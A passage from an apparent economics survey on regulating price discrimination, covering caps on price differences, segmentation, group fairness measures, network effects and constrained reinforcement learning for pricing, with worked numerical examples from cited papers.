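All these comparisons start from perfect price discrimination, where customers have no surplus to lose. The cap of 0.2 on the price difference, which helps customers in that case, hurts them if the seller knows only whether a valuation is above or below 0.5. Without the cap, that seller charges 0.25 and 0.50, which leaves customers a surplus of 0.156. With it, the seller raises the lower price to 0.30 and keeps the higher one, so consumer surplus falls to 0.145. A ban on price differences would force a single price and lower the surplus further, to 0.125.

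Bergemann and colleagues show that the outcomes segmentation can produce form a *surplus triangle*, with consumer surplus on the horizontal axis and profit on the vertical axis. In the running example, perfect price discrimination is the top corner. At both bottom corners, the seller earns only as much as it would with a single price. Customers get nothing at the left corner and the most that any segmentation can give them at the right corner. The single price lies halfway between these two corners.

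As ε falls from 1 to 0, the difference cap moves a fully informed seller along a straight line from the top corner to that halfway point. The cap therefore never gives customers more than half of what the best segmentation could. Combining the two ideas doesn't help, because a strict cap rules out the best segmentation. Under that segmentation, at the right-hand corner, everyone buys and the average price is 0.25. Customers with valuations near zero pay almost nothing, so someone else must pay more than 0.25, and a cap of 0.2 on the difference between prices forbids that.

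Bergemann and colleagues illustrate the triangle with five equally common valuations, 1 to 5. The best single price is 3, which gives a profit of 1.8 and a consumer surplus of 0.6. The division that is best for customers has these segments:

| Price | Share of all customers | Who is in the segment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | five ninths have valuation 1, one ninth each has 2, 3, 4 and 5 |
| 2 | 48% | a third have valuation 2, two ninths each have 3, 4 and 5 |
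| 3 | 16% | a third each have 3, 4 and 5 |

Profit is still 1.8 and everyone buys, so consumer surplus doubles to 1.2. But people with the same valuation pay different prices. Among those who value the product at 5, the price is 1 for 20 percent, 2 for 53 percent and 3 for 27 percent.

The same segmentation can produce both bottom corners of the triangle, because the seller in each segment is indifferent between charging any of the valuations present. In one such segment, half of the customers have a valuation of 1, and the shares with valuations of 2, 3, 4 and 5 are 1/6, 1/12, 1/20 and 1/5. Any whole-number price from 1 to 5 then earns the seller 1 per customer in the segment. If the seller charges 1, customers gain 1.28 each on average, and if it charges 5, they gain nothing. The designer of the segments can make the low price strictly better for the seller by including slightly fewer customers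 with high valuations.

When segmentation gives customers the most, no price is above the old single price, but segmentation that gives everyone the least can leave every price at or above it. A cap on the spread can't distinguish these cases because it limits the differences between prices, not their level.

The full triangle depends on each customer wanting one unit and on the market being divisible in any way. Bergemann and colleagues find that the range of outcomes shrinks but remains large when customers buy varying quantities or when the available data allow only some divisions.

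### Keeping prices inside an interval

*The Limits of Interval-Regulated Price Discrimination* (Munagala, Shen and Xu, 2024) studies a rule that requires every price to lie in a given interval, which limits the level of prices as well as their spread. In the main model, an intermediary such as a food-delivery platform knows customers' valuations but can't set the restaurant's prices. It can only divide customers into segments so that the restaurant's best price for each segment falls inside the interval.

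In their example, 30 percent of customers value the product at 1, 20 percent at 4, 20 percent at 5 and 30 percent at 10. Without segmentation, the seller charges 10, earns 3 per customer and leaves no consumer surplus. Suppose the interval runs from 4 to 5. The platform can put the customers who value the product at 4, half of those who value it at 5 and two thirds of those who value it at 10 into one segment, where the seller is willing to charge 4. It puts the rest of the customers with valuations of 5 and 10 into a second segment, where the seller is willing to charge 5. Customers who value the product at 1 can go in either segment, since they won't buy. The seller still earns 3 per customer, and consumer surplus rises to an average of 1.8 per customer.

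Munagala and colleagues prove that this works in general. If at least one segmentation keeps the seller's prices inside the interval, then there is one that also holds profit at the single-price level and gives customers all the remaining surplus possible at those prices. Compared with unrestricted segmentation, the only loss is the product's value to people who value it below the interval. In the example, customers could gain at most 2.1 without the interval, so the loss is 0.3.

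The possible outcomes form another, much smaller triangle. Customers in the example gain at least 1.6, whereas without the interval they could end up with nothing. They gain at least this much because the seller will charge 5 instead of 10 in a segment only if customers with valuation 10 don't outnumber those with valuation 5. At most 20 of the 30 percent can therefore pay 5, and the others pay 4. An interval protects customers when the platform favours the seller, while only slightly reducing what they can gain when it favours them.

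Segmentation cannot enforce every interval. No segmentation makes the seller charge 4 to everyone, because a price that is best in every segment would also be best in the whole market, where the seller prefers 10. Munagala and colleagues show that a platform that can dictate prices can use any interval, and that customers may then gain more than any segmentation could give them without regulation. If such a platform keeps prices between 1 and 5 in the example, the seller can earn at most 2.8 from a single price, and customers can gain up to 2.3.

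### Sharing the surplus among buyers

Segmentations with the same total consumer surplus can divide it very differently among customers. *Fair Price Discrimination* (Banerjee, Munagala and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with four equally common valuations, 1, 2, 5 and 6, where the best single price is 5. The method of Bergemann and colleagues and a later one by Ko and Munagala both produce segmentations that give customers the largest possible average surplus, 1. But with the earlier method, customers who value the product at 2 gain more than those who value it at 5.

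Banerjee and colleagues want surplus to rise with valuation, as it does under a single price, and its division among customers to be reasonable under many ideas of fairness at once. They consider every welfare function that treats customers alike, never falls when someone gains and ranks an even division at least as high as an uneven one. Examples include the sum of everyone's surplus and the surplus of the worst-off customer. Their main result is that every market has a single segmentation that achieves at least an eighth of the best possible value of every such function.

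Its building block is a segment with two valuations, mixed so that the seller earns the same by charging either one. With valuations of 2 and 5, for example, 40 percent of the segment have 5, and either price earns 2 per customer. The people with valuation 2 bring the price down but gain nothing, while those with 5 gain 3 each. To spread the benefit, the algorithm splits the customers at each valuation in half. One half can bring prices down for people with higher valuations, and the other half can benefit from people with lower ones. Starting from the lowest, the algorithm pairs each valuation with the next higher one that still has customers available. Finally, it averages the gains of neighbouring valuations where necessary, so that surplus rises with valuation, and halves the result.

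The table shows how much an average customer with each valuation gains. The last row follows from applying the algorithm to this market.

| Pricing | Valuation 1 | Valuation 2 | Valuation 5 | Valuation 6 | All customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single price of 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Method of Bergemann and colleagues | 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 3 | 1 |
| Method of Ko and Munagala | 0 | 0.14 | 1.43 | 2.43 | 1 |
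| Method of Banerjee and colleagues | 0 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.25 |

In this market, the universal method is a poor choice. Three of the four groups gain less from it than from the method of Bergemann and colleagues, and none gains more. Everyone still buys, so the surplus consumers lose goes to the seller, whose profit rises from 2.5 to 3.25. The argument for the universal method depends on other markets. Banerjee and colleagues prove that segmentations with the highest total consumer surplus can be worse than the best on some welfare function by an arbitrarily large factor. They also prove that no method can guarantee a factor below 1.5 in every market, so a better method with a guarantee between 1.5 and 8 may exist.

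None of these methods helps customers with the lowest valuation, because a seller never charges less than the lowest valuation in a segment, however the platform divides the market. Only a rule that applies to the price itself can help them.

### When customers influence one another's demand

The analysis so far assumes that what one customer pays does not affect what the product is worth to another. But a game played with friends is worth more to each player when the others play more. *Price Regulation with Spillovers* (Li and Zhou, 2025) models a monopolist selling to customers in a network whose purchases affect each other in this way. Each customer chooses how much to buy, and benefits more from buying an extra unit when their neighbours buy more. The parameter δ measures the strength of this effect.

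They show that a limit on price differences is inefficient at any fixed δ, because some other set of prices would leave customers better off without reducing the firm's profit. Under the limit, the firm can still move all its prices up or down together, whereas efficient regulation would lower every price, with the largest cuts for the best-connected customers. Individual price ceilings can achieve that, but only if the regulator sets each one at exactly the right level, which requires knowing the network, the firm's costs and how much each customer values the product.

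A limit can be inefficient and still help customers. The strictest one, a ban on price differences, always helps customers as a whole when spillovers are weak. Li and Zhou illustrate this with three core customers who are connected to each other, each with two followers who have no other connections. Suppose that there are no spillovers, the product is free to make, and a first unit is worth about 20 to core customers and 10 to followers. Without a ban, the firm charges core customers 10 and followers 5. Under a ban, it charges everyone 6.67, and total consumer surplus rises by a third, even though the followers lose more than half of theirs.

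Total surplus also rises, from 675 to 700. In the model of Xu and colleagues, a tighter cap always lowers total surplus, because charging different prices brings in customers who would not otherwise buy. Here the firm sells 60 units with or without the ban, but under a single price some of them go instead to the people who value them most.

When spillovers are strong, a ban can help or hurt customers, depending on whether the well-connected customers are also the ones who value the product more. At δ = 0.3, in a network where the model breaks down at about 0.37, the ban still raises consumer surplus by 6 percent in the example. If the valuations are swapped, so that core customers have valuations of 10 and followers have valuations of 20, the ban lowers consumer surplus by 4 percent and also lowers profit. It raises the core customers' price from 5 to 7.33, so they buy less, which makes the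 product less valuable to everyone connected to them.

As spillovers approach their maximum strength, the percentage effect of any limit on price differences shrinks to zero, whether the limit was helping or hurting. Profit and consumer surplus then depend almost entirely on a single average price, weighted toward well-connected customers. A firm that has to bring its prices closer together can keep that average unchanged.

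## What happens when prices must treat groups of customers alike?

Unlike caps on price dispersion, which compare individuals, anti-discrimination law usually compares groups, such as men and women. A seller can treat two groups equally in one respect and very differently in another. Cohen and colleagues define four ways to measure the gap between groups and work out how requiring each gap to shrink affects the seller and its customers.

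Their seller offers one product, at unit cost c, to two groups and sets one price for each. It knows how valuations are distributed within each group but can't tell the members of a group apart. Call the group with lower valuations the low group and the other the high group, with prices p_L and p_H. The seller's problem is to

*maximize R_L(p_L) + R_H(p_H), subject to |M_L(p_L) − M_H(p_H)| ≤ (1−α)G.*

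R is the profit from a group and M is the chosen measure. G is the gap in M at the prices the seller would pick without a constraint, and α is the fairness level.

Under *price fairness*, M is the price itself, as in New York's ban on gender-based pricing. Under *demand fairness*, M is the share of the group that buys, which would suit a college that wants students from every background to be equally able to enrol. Under *surplus fairness*, M is the average consumer surplus per member of the group. Under *no-purchase valuation fairness*, M is the average valuation of the people who don't buy, so that one group's non-buyers don't miss out on much more than the other's.

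### Why the four measures conflict

No pair of prices can close all four gaps completely unless both groups have the same average valuation. The proof rests on an identity that holds for any group at any price:

*average valuation = price × share who buy + average surplus + average valuation of non-buyers × share who don't buy.*

In the running example at a price of 0.5, this is 0.25 + 0.125 + 0.125 = 0.5. If two groups match on all four measures, every term on the right is the same for both, so their average valuations must be equal.

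Equal average valuations are necessary but not sufficient. Cohen and colleagues give an example in which one group's valuations are uniform between 0 and 2 and the other's are exponential, both with an average of 1. Charging both groups 1.594 equalizes price and demand, but no positive prices equalize any other pair of measures.

Under linear demand, where each group's valuations run evenly from 0 to some maximum, price and no-purchase valuation are the only two measures that can be equal across groups at the same time. As long as some of a group still buys, its average non-buyer's valuation is half the price, so equal prices make this measure equal too. But equal prices leave different shares of the two groups buying. If prices are set to equalize those shares instead, the group with the higher maximum gets more surplus, because its buyers' valuations are further above the price. With exponential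 demand, no two of the four gaps can close together at any positive price. A regulator therefore has to choose one measure to equalize or accept partial progress on several.

### When equal prices push a group out

Cohen and colleagues illustrate the consequences with two groups of customers. The low group makes up 35 percent of customers and has valuations between 0 and 1, while the high group makes up 65 percent and has valuations between 0 and 4.5. Each unit costs 0.6. They report the results as curves, and the values below come from solving the model.

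| Constraint | Price, low group | Price, high group | Profit | Surplus per person, low group | Surplus per person, high group | Total consumer surplus | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 2.55 | 0.563 | 0.020 | 0.423 | 0.282 | 0.845 |
| Price, α = 0.21 | 0.91 | 2.29 | 0.549 | 0.004 | 0.543 | 0.354 | 0.904 |
| Price, α = 0.22 or more | 2.55 | 2.55 | 0.549 | 0 | 0.423 | 0.275 | 0.824 |
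| Demand, α = 1 | 0.59 | 2.66 | 0.546 | 0.083 | 0.375 | 0.273 | 0.819 |
| Surplus, α = 1 | 0.33 | 3.08 | 0.446 | 0.223 | 0.223 | 0.223 | 0.668 |
| No-purchase valuation, α = 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.202 | 0 | 1.361 | 0.885 | 1.087 |

A little price fairness raises total surplus. The seller moves the two prices closer together, so it loses some low-group buyers and gains some high-group buyers. Under linear demand the loss and gain are equal, so total sales don't change, but units move from people who value the product at 0.80 to 0.91 to people who value it at 2.29 to 2.55. At α = 0.21, consumer surplus is 26 percent higher than without the rule and profit is 2.5 percent lower. The first moves toward equal prices reduce profit the least, because profit is flat near its maximum.

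Only the high group gains. The low group's price rises from the start, and by α = 0.21 it has lost nearly four fifths of its surplus. This is what the rule was meant to do if the high group is a protected minority that the seller was overcharging, but if the low group is poorer, it hurts the people the rule was probably meant to help.

Past a certain level, the seller gives up on the low group. Closing a share α of the price gap while serving both groups costs it about 0.313α² in profit. Its alternative is to charge everyone 2.55, which satisfies any price-fairness rule perfectly. Nobody in the low group buys at that price, but they were contributing only 0.014 to profit. The two options cost the same when 0.313α² = 0.014, at α ≈ 0.21. In general, for groups of size n_L and n_H with highest valuations b_L and b_H, the threshold is

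*√[(n_L b_H + n_H b_L) / (n_H b_L)] × (b_L − c) / (b_H − b_L).*

If the threshold is 1 or more, the seller never drops the low group. That would happen here if the high group's valuations reached only 1.5 instead of 4.5. The threshold falls as the high group's share of the population grows, because the low group then matters less to profit.

When the seller drops the low group, profit and consumer surplus are each 2.5 percent lower than without the constraint. The best and worst levels of α are also right next to each other. Cohen and colleagues give the threshold in this example as 0.22, but their formula gives 0.211. A regulator who set α at 0.22 to get the largest benefit would have pushed the low group out of the market. A real regulator would also have to estimate the valuations and the cost.

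### What the other three measures do

Demand fairness moves prices in the opposite direction. The low group already buys less often (20 percent against 43 percent), so the seller lowers that group's price and raises the high group's. At α = 1, the seller gains 4.5 low-group buyers for each high-group buyer it loses. But on average, the new buyers value the product at about 0.10 more than it costs to make, while the lost buyers valued it at about 2.0 more. Total surplus therefore falls even though sales rise. Cohen and colleagues prove that under linear demand, profit, consumer surplus and total surplus all fall steadily as α rises.

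They call this a lose-lose outcome, which is true of the totals, but the low group gains. Its surplus per person quadruples, from 0.020 to 0.083. If a gain to the low group counts 1.4 times as much as the same gain to the high group, the rule makes consumers slightly better off overall.

No-purchase valuation fairness has the opposite problem. For small α it works exactly like price fairness. Once nobody in the low group buys, raising that group's price can't move the average valuation of its non-buyers above 0.5, so the seller has to keep cutting the high group's price to close more of the gap. Total surplus therefore rises at every level of α, and Cohen and colleagues conclude that this measure does at least as well as the others on total surplus. In their example, however, the low group stops buying at α ≈ 0.39 and doesn't resume at any higher α. At α = 1, consumer surplus has tripled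 but all of it goes to the high group, and the seller has lost 64 percent of its profit.

These results mostly hold in richer versions of the model. With more than two groups, a small amount of price fairness still raises total surplus, and demand and surplus fairness still lower it. But total surplus no longer always ends up below its original level when the seller drops a group under price fairness. In simulations by Cohen and colleagues with exponential, logistic and log-log demand, too much price fairness could still lead the seller to abandon low-valuation groups, but no-purchase valuation fairness no longer raised total surplus at every level. With log-log demand, demand fairness could raise or lower total surplus.

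A seller may also be allowed to use some data, such as purchase history, but not the protected attribute. If the rule still applies to average differences between the protected groups, price fairness still raises total surplus as long as every group buys. The other three measures can then raise or lower total surplus.

All of this assumes the seller already knows demand. *Fairness-aware Online Price Discrimination with Nonparametric Demand Models* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) studies a seller that has to learn demand while obeying the same kind of constraint. *Learning Fair Demand Models* (2026) applies fairness criteria at the earlier stage of estimating demand.

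### Equalizing surplus does not protect it

In the example, surplus fairness reduces total surplus the most, even though it sounds like the measure closest to consumer welfare. About half of the original gap of 0.40 per person closes because the low group gains surplus, and the other half closes because the high group loses it. Total consumer surplus falls by 21 percent, and so does profit.

The seller and the high group would both do better if the rule only set a floor on the low group's surplus. Suppose that floor were 0.223 per person, the amount the low group gets under full surplus fairness. The seller would still charge the low group 0.33 but would have no reason to raise the high group's price above 2.55. Profit would fall by 14 percent instead of 21 percent, and the high group would keep its surplus of 0.423.

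The problem is worse when the seller knows each customer's valuation. Philipp Strack and Kai Hao Yang point out in *Non-Discriminatory Personalized Pricing* that perfect price discrimination then fully satisfies surplus fairness, because it leaves both groups with zero surplus. A rule against gaps in surplus would therefore not limit such a seller.

### When every price must be equally common in both groups

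Strack and Yang instead study a rule about prices. Among customers who cost the same to serve, each price must be equally common in both groups. The seller may still personalize prices, even by using the protected attribute. The rule reflects the legal idea of *disparate impact*, which concerns unequal results, whatever data produced them.

The rule turns pricing into a matching problem. If two groups are the same size and each price must be equally common in both, the seller can pair each customer in one group with a customer in the other and offer both the same price. For each pair, the seller either charges the lower valuation and sells to both customers or charges the higher one and sells to one. With no production cost, its loss compared with perfect price discrimination is the smaller of two amounts, the difference between the valuations or the lower valuation itself. The seller therefore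 loses least on pairs whose valuations are nearly equal or include one close to zero.

In one example, four low-group customers have valuations of 1, 4, 6 and 9, and four high-group customers have valuations of 3, 7, 9 and 14. The seller does best by pairing 1 with 14, 4 with 3, 6 with 7, and 9 with 9, and charging the pairs 14, 3, 6 and 9 respectively, so each group faces the same four prices. The low-group customer with a valuation of 4 and the high-group customer with a valuation of 7 each gain 1. The customers with the highest valuations pay all they are willing to, and the customer with a valuation of 1 faces a price of 14 and does not buy.

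| Rule | Revenue | Surplus, low group | Surplus, high group | Customers who don't buy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (everyone pays their valuation) | 53 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Each price equally common in both groups | 50 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Prices and purchases both equally common | 40 | 0 | 13 | 0 |
| One price for everyone (6) | 30 | 3 | 12 | 3 |

Strack and Yang prove that the same pattern holds for a wide class of markets with continuous valuations. Customers with middling valuations gain, those with the highest pay their full valuation, and those with the lowest don't buy. The customer with a valuation of 1 is useful to the seller because she won't buy at 14. The seller loses almost nothing by offering her that price, and doing so allows it to charge 14 to someone who will pay it.

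Under this rule, the seller always keeps more than half of the total surplus available, and at least 77 percent if the high group's potential gains from trade are 40 percent larger than the low group's. In simulations with exponential valuations, equal groups and no cost, it kept at least 95 percent, compared with less than 40 percent under the best single price.

Which group gains more depends on their sizes as well as their valuations. As a group's share of the population grows, the seller fits its prices more closely to that group and leaves it with less surplus, which falls to almost zero when the group makes up nearly the whole market. The rule can therefore favour a small minority, whether or not that minority is disadvantaged. The low group's gain is also not guaranteed, because other price schemes earn the seller the same profit and leave the low group with anything from that gain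 down to nothing. The high group's surplus is the same under all of these schemes.

A stricter rule would require the groups to match in purchases as well as in the prices offered. The seller's best response is to pair customers across the groups by rank, lowest with lowest and highest with highest, and charge each pair the lower valuation. With no production cost, everyone buys, but every low-group customer pays their full valuation and all the consumer surplus goes to the high group, as the third row of the table shows. If the low group has low valuations because it is poor, this stronger protection makes it worse off. In other markets the high group may be the disadvantaged one, for instance if its members are willing to pay more only because they have fewer alternatives.

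In some markets the rule protects nobody. Suppose the product in the example costs 5 to make. Serving the customers with valuations of 1, 3 and 4 would now lose money, so the seller gives up no profit by offering them prices above their valuations. It pairs customers across the two groups, matching valuations of 1 with 14, 4 with 7, 6 with 3, and 9 with 9, and charges the pairs 14, 7, 6 and 9 respectively. Each price is again equally common in both groups, but everyone who buys pays exactly their valuation.

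Strack and Yang show that this happens when the share of the low group that values the product below cost is large enough relative to the difference between the two groups' valuations. If valuations are exponential and average twice as high in the high group, their condition implies that the seller can take everything unless the low group's average valuation is more than about 3.5 times the cost. This could matter in practice because credit and insurance, the markets they have in mind, can involve substantial costs for each customer. A regulator who compared only the prices offered would find no difference between the groups.

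### Customers who compare prices with their friends

Individual customers can also feel cheated when group averages match, particularly if they find out what their friends paid. One response is to limit the price difference between each pair of friends. *Personalized Pricing in Social Networks with Individual and Group Fairness Considerations* (Chen, Qian and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work showing that such limits lead to nearly uniform pricing in most networks, so its own model limits only the difference in average price between two groups. The model still includes the effect of friends' prices on demand. A customer is less likely to buy if she pays more than her friends' average price and more likely to buy if she pays less, and the first effect is stronger.

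The pricing model is a graph neural network, which combines each customer's data with data from the people they are connected to, and it is trained to set prices that maximize profit. It doesn't receive the customer's gender, but it could infer gender from other attributes. To counter this, a second model is trained to predict gender from the pricing model's internal representation of each customer, and the pricing model is trained to make that prediction fail. Training also penalizes the pricing model in proportion to the gap in average price between men and women.

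Chen and colleagues tested the method on two samples of about 67,000 users each from Pokec, a Slovak social network. The friendships and profiles are real, but the researchers simulated willingness to pay from gender and ten other attributes. In one version of the model, tested on the first sample with linear demand, men's and women's average prices differed by 5.80 without either addition, and profit was 11.08 per customer. With both additions, the gap fell to 0.16 and profit to 10.85, a loss of about 2 percent. The price penalty accounted for most of the reduction in the gap, bringing it down to 0.34 on its own, compared with 3.41 for the second model alone.

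These results suggest that a limit on average prices can cost the seller little profit when it has plenty of other data to price on. The experiments didn't measure consumer welfare. Chen and colleagues set the limit at 0.5, but they trained the models with a penalty and used the limit only to choose among them afterward. The most profitable version on that sample had an average gap of 0.43 over five runs, with a standard error of 0.16, which implies that at least one run exceeded the limit. When they trained a model on only 30 percent of the users and applied it to a larger network, it still earned over 97 percent of a retrained model's profit, but the gap exceeded the limit.

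The network model made customers feel better treated, on average, by charging the most to people with the most friends. Many people compare their own price with a popular customer's, so raising that customer's price makes all of them feel that they got a good deal. Li and Zhou's efficient regulation instead gives the best-connected customers the largest price cuts, because in their model demand rises when friends buy more, not when friends are charged more. The network model's reported profits depend heavily on the assumed effect of price comparisons. In the version with a gap of 0.16, feeling favoured multiplied customers' chance of buying by an average of about 1.76, and the formula allows that chance to exceed 100 percent.

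## How do reinforcement-learning systems keep to a limit on consumer harm?

So far the seller has set its prices once, but pricing software usually sets them repeatedly, and each price affects what the seller can do next. A promoter who sells concert tickets cheaply today has fewer left for people who would pay more next week. An insurer that raises a loyal customer's premium earns more this year but may lose her at the next renewal. Prices also determine what the seller learns, since a shop that always charges 0.5 never finds out how many people would buy at 0.4.

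*Towards Affordable Energy* (Aguilar Escamilla, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) simulates an electricity utility that pays households to use less power when wholesale prices are high. Households that receive many offers in a row become less likely to accept the next one, and each payment uses up part of a limited budget. The utility may therefore do better to save its money today if it expects a heat wave tomorrow. A utility that solved a separate static problem every day would not account for how today's offers affect later days.

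*Reinforcement learning* uses trial and error to find a *policy* for such decisions, which is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. The software tries actions, in a simulation or on real customers, and observes the results. It then adjusts the policy to favour actions that lead to a higher total reward. If revenue is the only reward, nothing in this process protects customers.

### Revenue as reward, harm as cost

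A *constrained Markov decision process* adds a limit to such a problem. In each period t, the seller observes the *state*, such as the remaining stock and each customer's purchase history, and chooses a price. The price produces revenue r_t and harm c_t, and it influences the next state. The seller's problem is to

*maximize E[Σ γ^t r_t], subject to E[Σ γ^t c_t] ≤ d,*

where E is the expected value, d is the limit on total harm and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. For a floor of 0.18 on consumer surplus, c_t can be 0.18 minus the surplus in period t, with d set to zero.

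The discount applies to harm as well as revenue. With γ = 0.95, harm fifty periods from now counts 8 percent as much as the same harm today. A regulator might not accept this discounting for harm to customers, even though it is ordinary for money.

Small problems of this kind can be solved exactly, as Rawat explains in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (2026). The seller chooses how often each combination of state and price should occur, rather than choosing a price for each state. Total revenue and total harm are both weighted sums of these frequencies, so the problem becomes a linear program. If at least one policy stays strictly within the limit, the solution has a multiplier λ with the same meaning as in the static problem.

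Under a limit, the best policy may have to choose some actions at random. With one limit, it mixes at most two policies, each of which always takes the same action in a given state. In Rawat's simplest example, an owner can keep or replace an engine, under a budget for replacements, and the best randomized policy earns 35 percent more than the best policy that doesn't randomize.

A linear program needs a variable for every combination of state and price, which is impractical if the state includes the history of every customer. Sellers with larger problems have to learn a policy from experience instead.

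### Training with a multiplier

The most common approach is to fold the limit into the reward and adjust its weight during training:

1. Start with λ = 0.
2. Train the policy to maximize revenue minus λ times harm.
3. Run the policy and measure how far harm exceeds the limit.
4. Add that excess, times a step size η, to λ. If harm is below the limit, λ falls, but never below zero.
5. Return to step 2.

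This method is called dual ascent. In the running example with a floor of 0.18, the price that maximizes revenue minus λ times harm is (1−λ)/(2−λ). The table shows the results for a step size of 2.

| Round | λ | Price | Revenue | Surplus | Shortfall from 0.18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.125 | 0.055 |
| 2 | 0.110 | 0.471 | 0.249 | 0.140 | 0.040 |
| 3 | 0.190 | 0.447 | 0.247 | 0.153 | 0.027 |
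| 4 | 0.245 | 0.430 | 0.245 | 0.162 | 0.018 |
| 5 | 0.280 | 0.419 | 0.243 | 0.169 | 0.011 |
| 6 | 0.302 | 0.411 | 0.242 | 0.173 | 0.007 |
| 11 | 0.331 | 0.401 | 0.240 | 0.180 | 0.0004 |

The multiplier λ climbs toward 1/3 and the price falls toward 0.4, which is the solution to the static problem. But surplus is below the floor in every round. Since each round adds twice the shortfall to λ, and λ rises by 1/3 in total, the shortfalls must add up to 1/6. If the seller trains on real customers, those customers get 1/6 less surplus in total than the floor requires.

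A larger step size reduces the total shortfall, but only up to a point. With a step size of 10, λ jumps from 0 to 0.55 after the first round. The price drops to 0.31 and surplus rises to 0.238, well above the floor, so λ falls back to zero and the price returns to 0.5. This cycle repeats forever. Average surplus is 0.181, which meets the floor, although customers get only 0.125 in every other round. The seller also earns less, with average revenue of 0.232 instead of 0.240.

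Rawat describes a remedy by Stooke and colleagues, who borrowed the PID controller from engineering. Plain dual ascent responds only to the accumulated violation. The controller also responds to the current violation and to whether it is growing or shrinking, so λ can start to fall before surplus overshoots the floor.

In some markets, λ has to keep changing. In the earlier market, where customers value the product at either 1 or 0.5, no fixed weight can replace a surplus floor of 0.06. If λ is updated in small steps, it stays near 1/3 and the seller switches between prices of 1 and 0.5, charging 0.5 in about a fifth of the rounds. Surplus then averages 0.06, as required. But if the seller stops training and keeps the last policy, surplus will be either 0 or 0.3.

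In real systems, the policy is usually a neural network that has only partly adapted to the current λ before λ changes again, and a limited sample of customers gives a noisy measure of harm. According to Rawat, the dominant method in practice is PPO-Lagrangian. It trains two further networks, one to predict future revenue and one to predict future harm. It favours prices whose predicted gain in revenue exceeds λ times the predicted increase in harm, and keeps each change to the policy small.

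### What the methods guarantee

In theory, the right multiplier leads to the best policy within the limit. Rawat credits Paternain and colleagues with proving this in 2019 for policies that can represent any rule. Less flexible policies, such as a neural network of a given size, have an error that depends on what they can represent. Ding and colleagues showed that lost reward and excess harm both shrink in proportion to 1/√T over T updates, so halving the excess harm takes four times as many updates. These results don't bound the harm from any single policy during training.

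*Constrained policy optimization*, which Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, aims to stay within the limit throughout training. At each step, it looks for the policy with the highest predicted revenue among those close to the current one with predicted harm within the limit. In the running example, it could start at a price of 0.3, which gives customers more than the floor requires, and raise the price in small steps toward 0.4. Dual ascent approaches the same price from above. During training, the seller therefore gives up some revenue with constrained policy optimization, whereas customers get less than the floor requires with dual ascent.

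If every step were solved exactly, harm could exceed the limit only by a bounded amount, and that bound shrinks with the size of the step. The bound also contains the factor 1/(1−γ)², which is 400 at γ = 0.95 and 10,000 at γ = 0.99, so it is loose for a seller that looks far ahead. Rawat adds that the practical algorithm solves only an approximation, to which the guarantee doesn't apply.

If a system trains in a simulation, violating the limit during training harms no real customers. But how well the resulting policy works depends on the accuracy of the demand estimates used to simulate customers.

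Rawat tests dual ascent on a factory that has to limit its carbon emissions. The example doesn't involve consumers, but its right answer is known, so it shows how well the method works. The factory chooses how much to produce and whether to use dirty energy or more expensive clean energy. Its limit is 31.35 units of discounted emissions, 30 percent of what it would emit under the most profitable policy.

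| Method | Discounted profit | Discounted emissions | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact solution within the limit | 186.4 | 31.35 | 1.20 |
| Learning without the limit | 257.8 | 99.08 | none |
| Learning with dual ascent | 178.4 | 28.44 | 1.40 |

The learned policy earned about 4 percent less than the exact solution and emitted 9 percent less than it was allowed to. Part of the profit gap arises because Rawat measured the learned policies over only 100 periods. Another likely reason is that the exact solution randomizes between clean and dirty energy in one state, while the learned policy doesn't. The multiplier barely overshot before it settled.

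The emissions figure is an average over ten training runs with a standard error of 3.60. If all ten runs had stayed within the limit, the standard error could not have been above 3, so at least one run must have exceeded the limit. A company would normally deploy the policy from a single run, which could be one that exceeded the limit.

### Meeting the average at a few customers' expense

Suppose 10 percent of the customers in the running example are loyal. They all value the product at 1 and never look elsewhere. The other 90 percent have valuations spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the seller can charge the two groups different prices.

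| Floor | Price, loyal | Price, others | Revenue | Average surplus, loyal | Average surplus, everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.325 | 0 | 0.113 |
| 0.18 on average | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.309 | 0 | 0.180 |
| 0.18 for each group | 0.82 | 0.40 | 0.298 | 0.18 | 0.180 |

The seller can meet a floor on the average without giving loyal customers anything. A discount for loyal customers only transfers money to them, while a discount for other customers also brings in new buyers, so dual ascent gives the whole improvement to the other customers. The British insurers mentioned earlier treated their loyal customers much the same way. A separate floor for each group fixes the problem but lowers revenue by another 3.6 percent. It also requires a multiplier for each group, which the seller has to estimate from fewer customers.

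An expected value also averages over chance outcomes. *HetGPS* (2026), a paper on electric-vehicle charging, notes that voltage can sometimes leave its permitted range even if the expected violation is within its limit. Similarly, a policy could keep electricity bills low in most winters but ruin some households in a bad one.

In *Lagrangian or Lyapunov?*, Jeong, Ko and Hong (2026) use simulated mobile networks to study budgets that must hold every time. They compare multipliers that change only between training runs with multipliers that change at every time step, based on running tallies of overspending called *virtual queues*. A pricing system could use such a tally to lower prices later in a season if customers had gained too little so far. The queues came close to their final performance after one training run, but they could respond late when budgets were tight because a tally takes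 time to build up. Neither method guarantees that the budgets hold, so Jeong and colleagues ensure it by blocking any action that would break one.

### Limits on each customer and on the worst outcomes

Price limits are the easiest to enforce for every customer, because the seller controls prices directly. *LLM-Enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Unified Electric Vehicles-Charging Station-Grid Optimization* (2026), for example, keeps charging prices between a minimum and a maximum. Those bounds are meant to keep the station viable and competitive, but a consumer-protection rule could take the same form.

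Letting the software choose prices freely and correcting them afterwards can lose more revenue than applying the limit from the start. For example, the seller that knows only whether a valuation is above or below 0.5 charges 0.25 and 0.50. To meet a cap of 0.2 on the price difference, it could move both prices by the same amount, to 0.275 and 0.475, which would lower revenue by 4.2 percent. Raising only the lower price, to 0.30, would lower revenue by 0.8 percent. *Constrained Pricing under Finite Mixtures of Logit* (2026) uses a more realistic model of one-time pricing and reports that such corrections lose much more revenue than optimizing within the constraints from the start.

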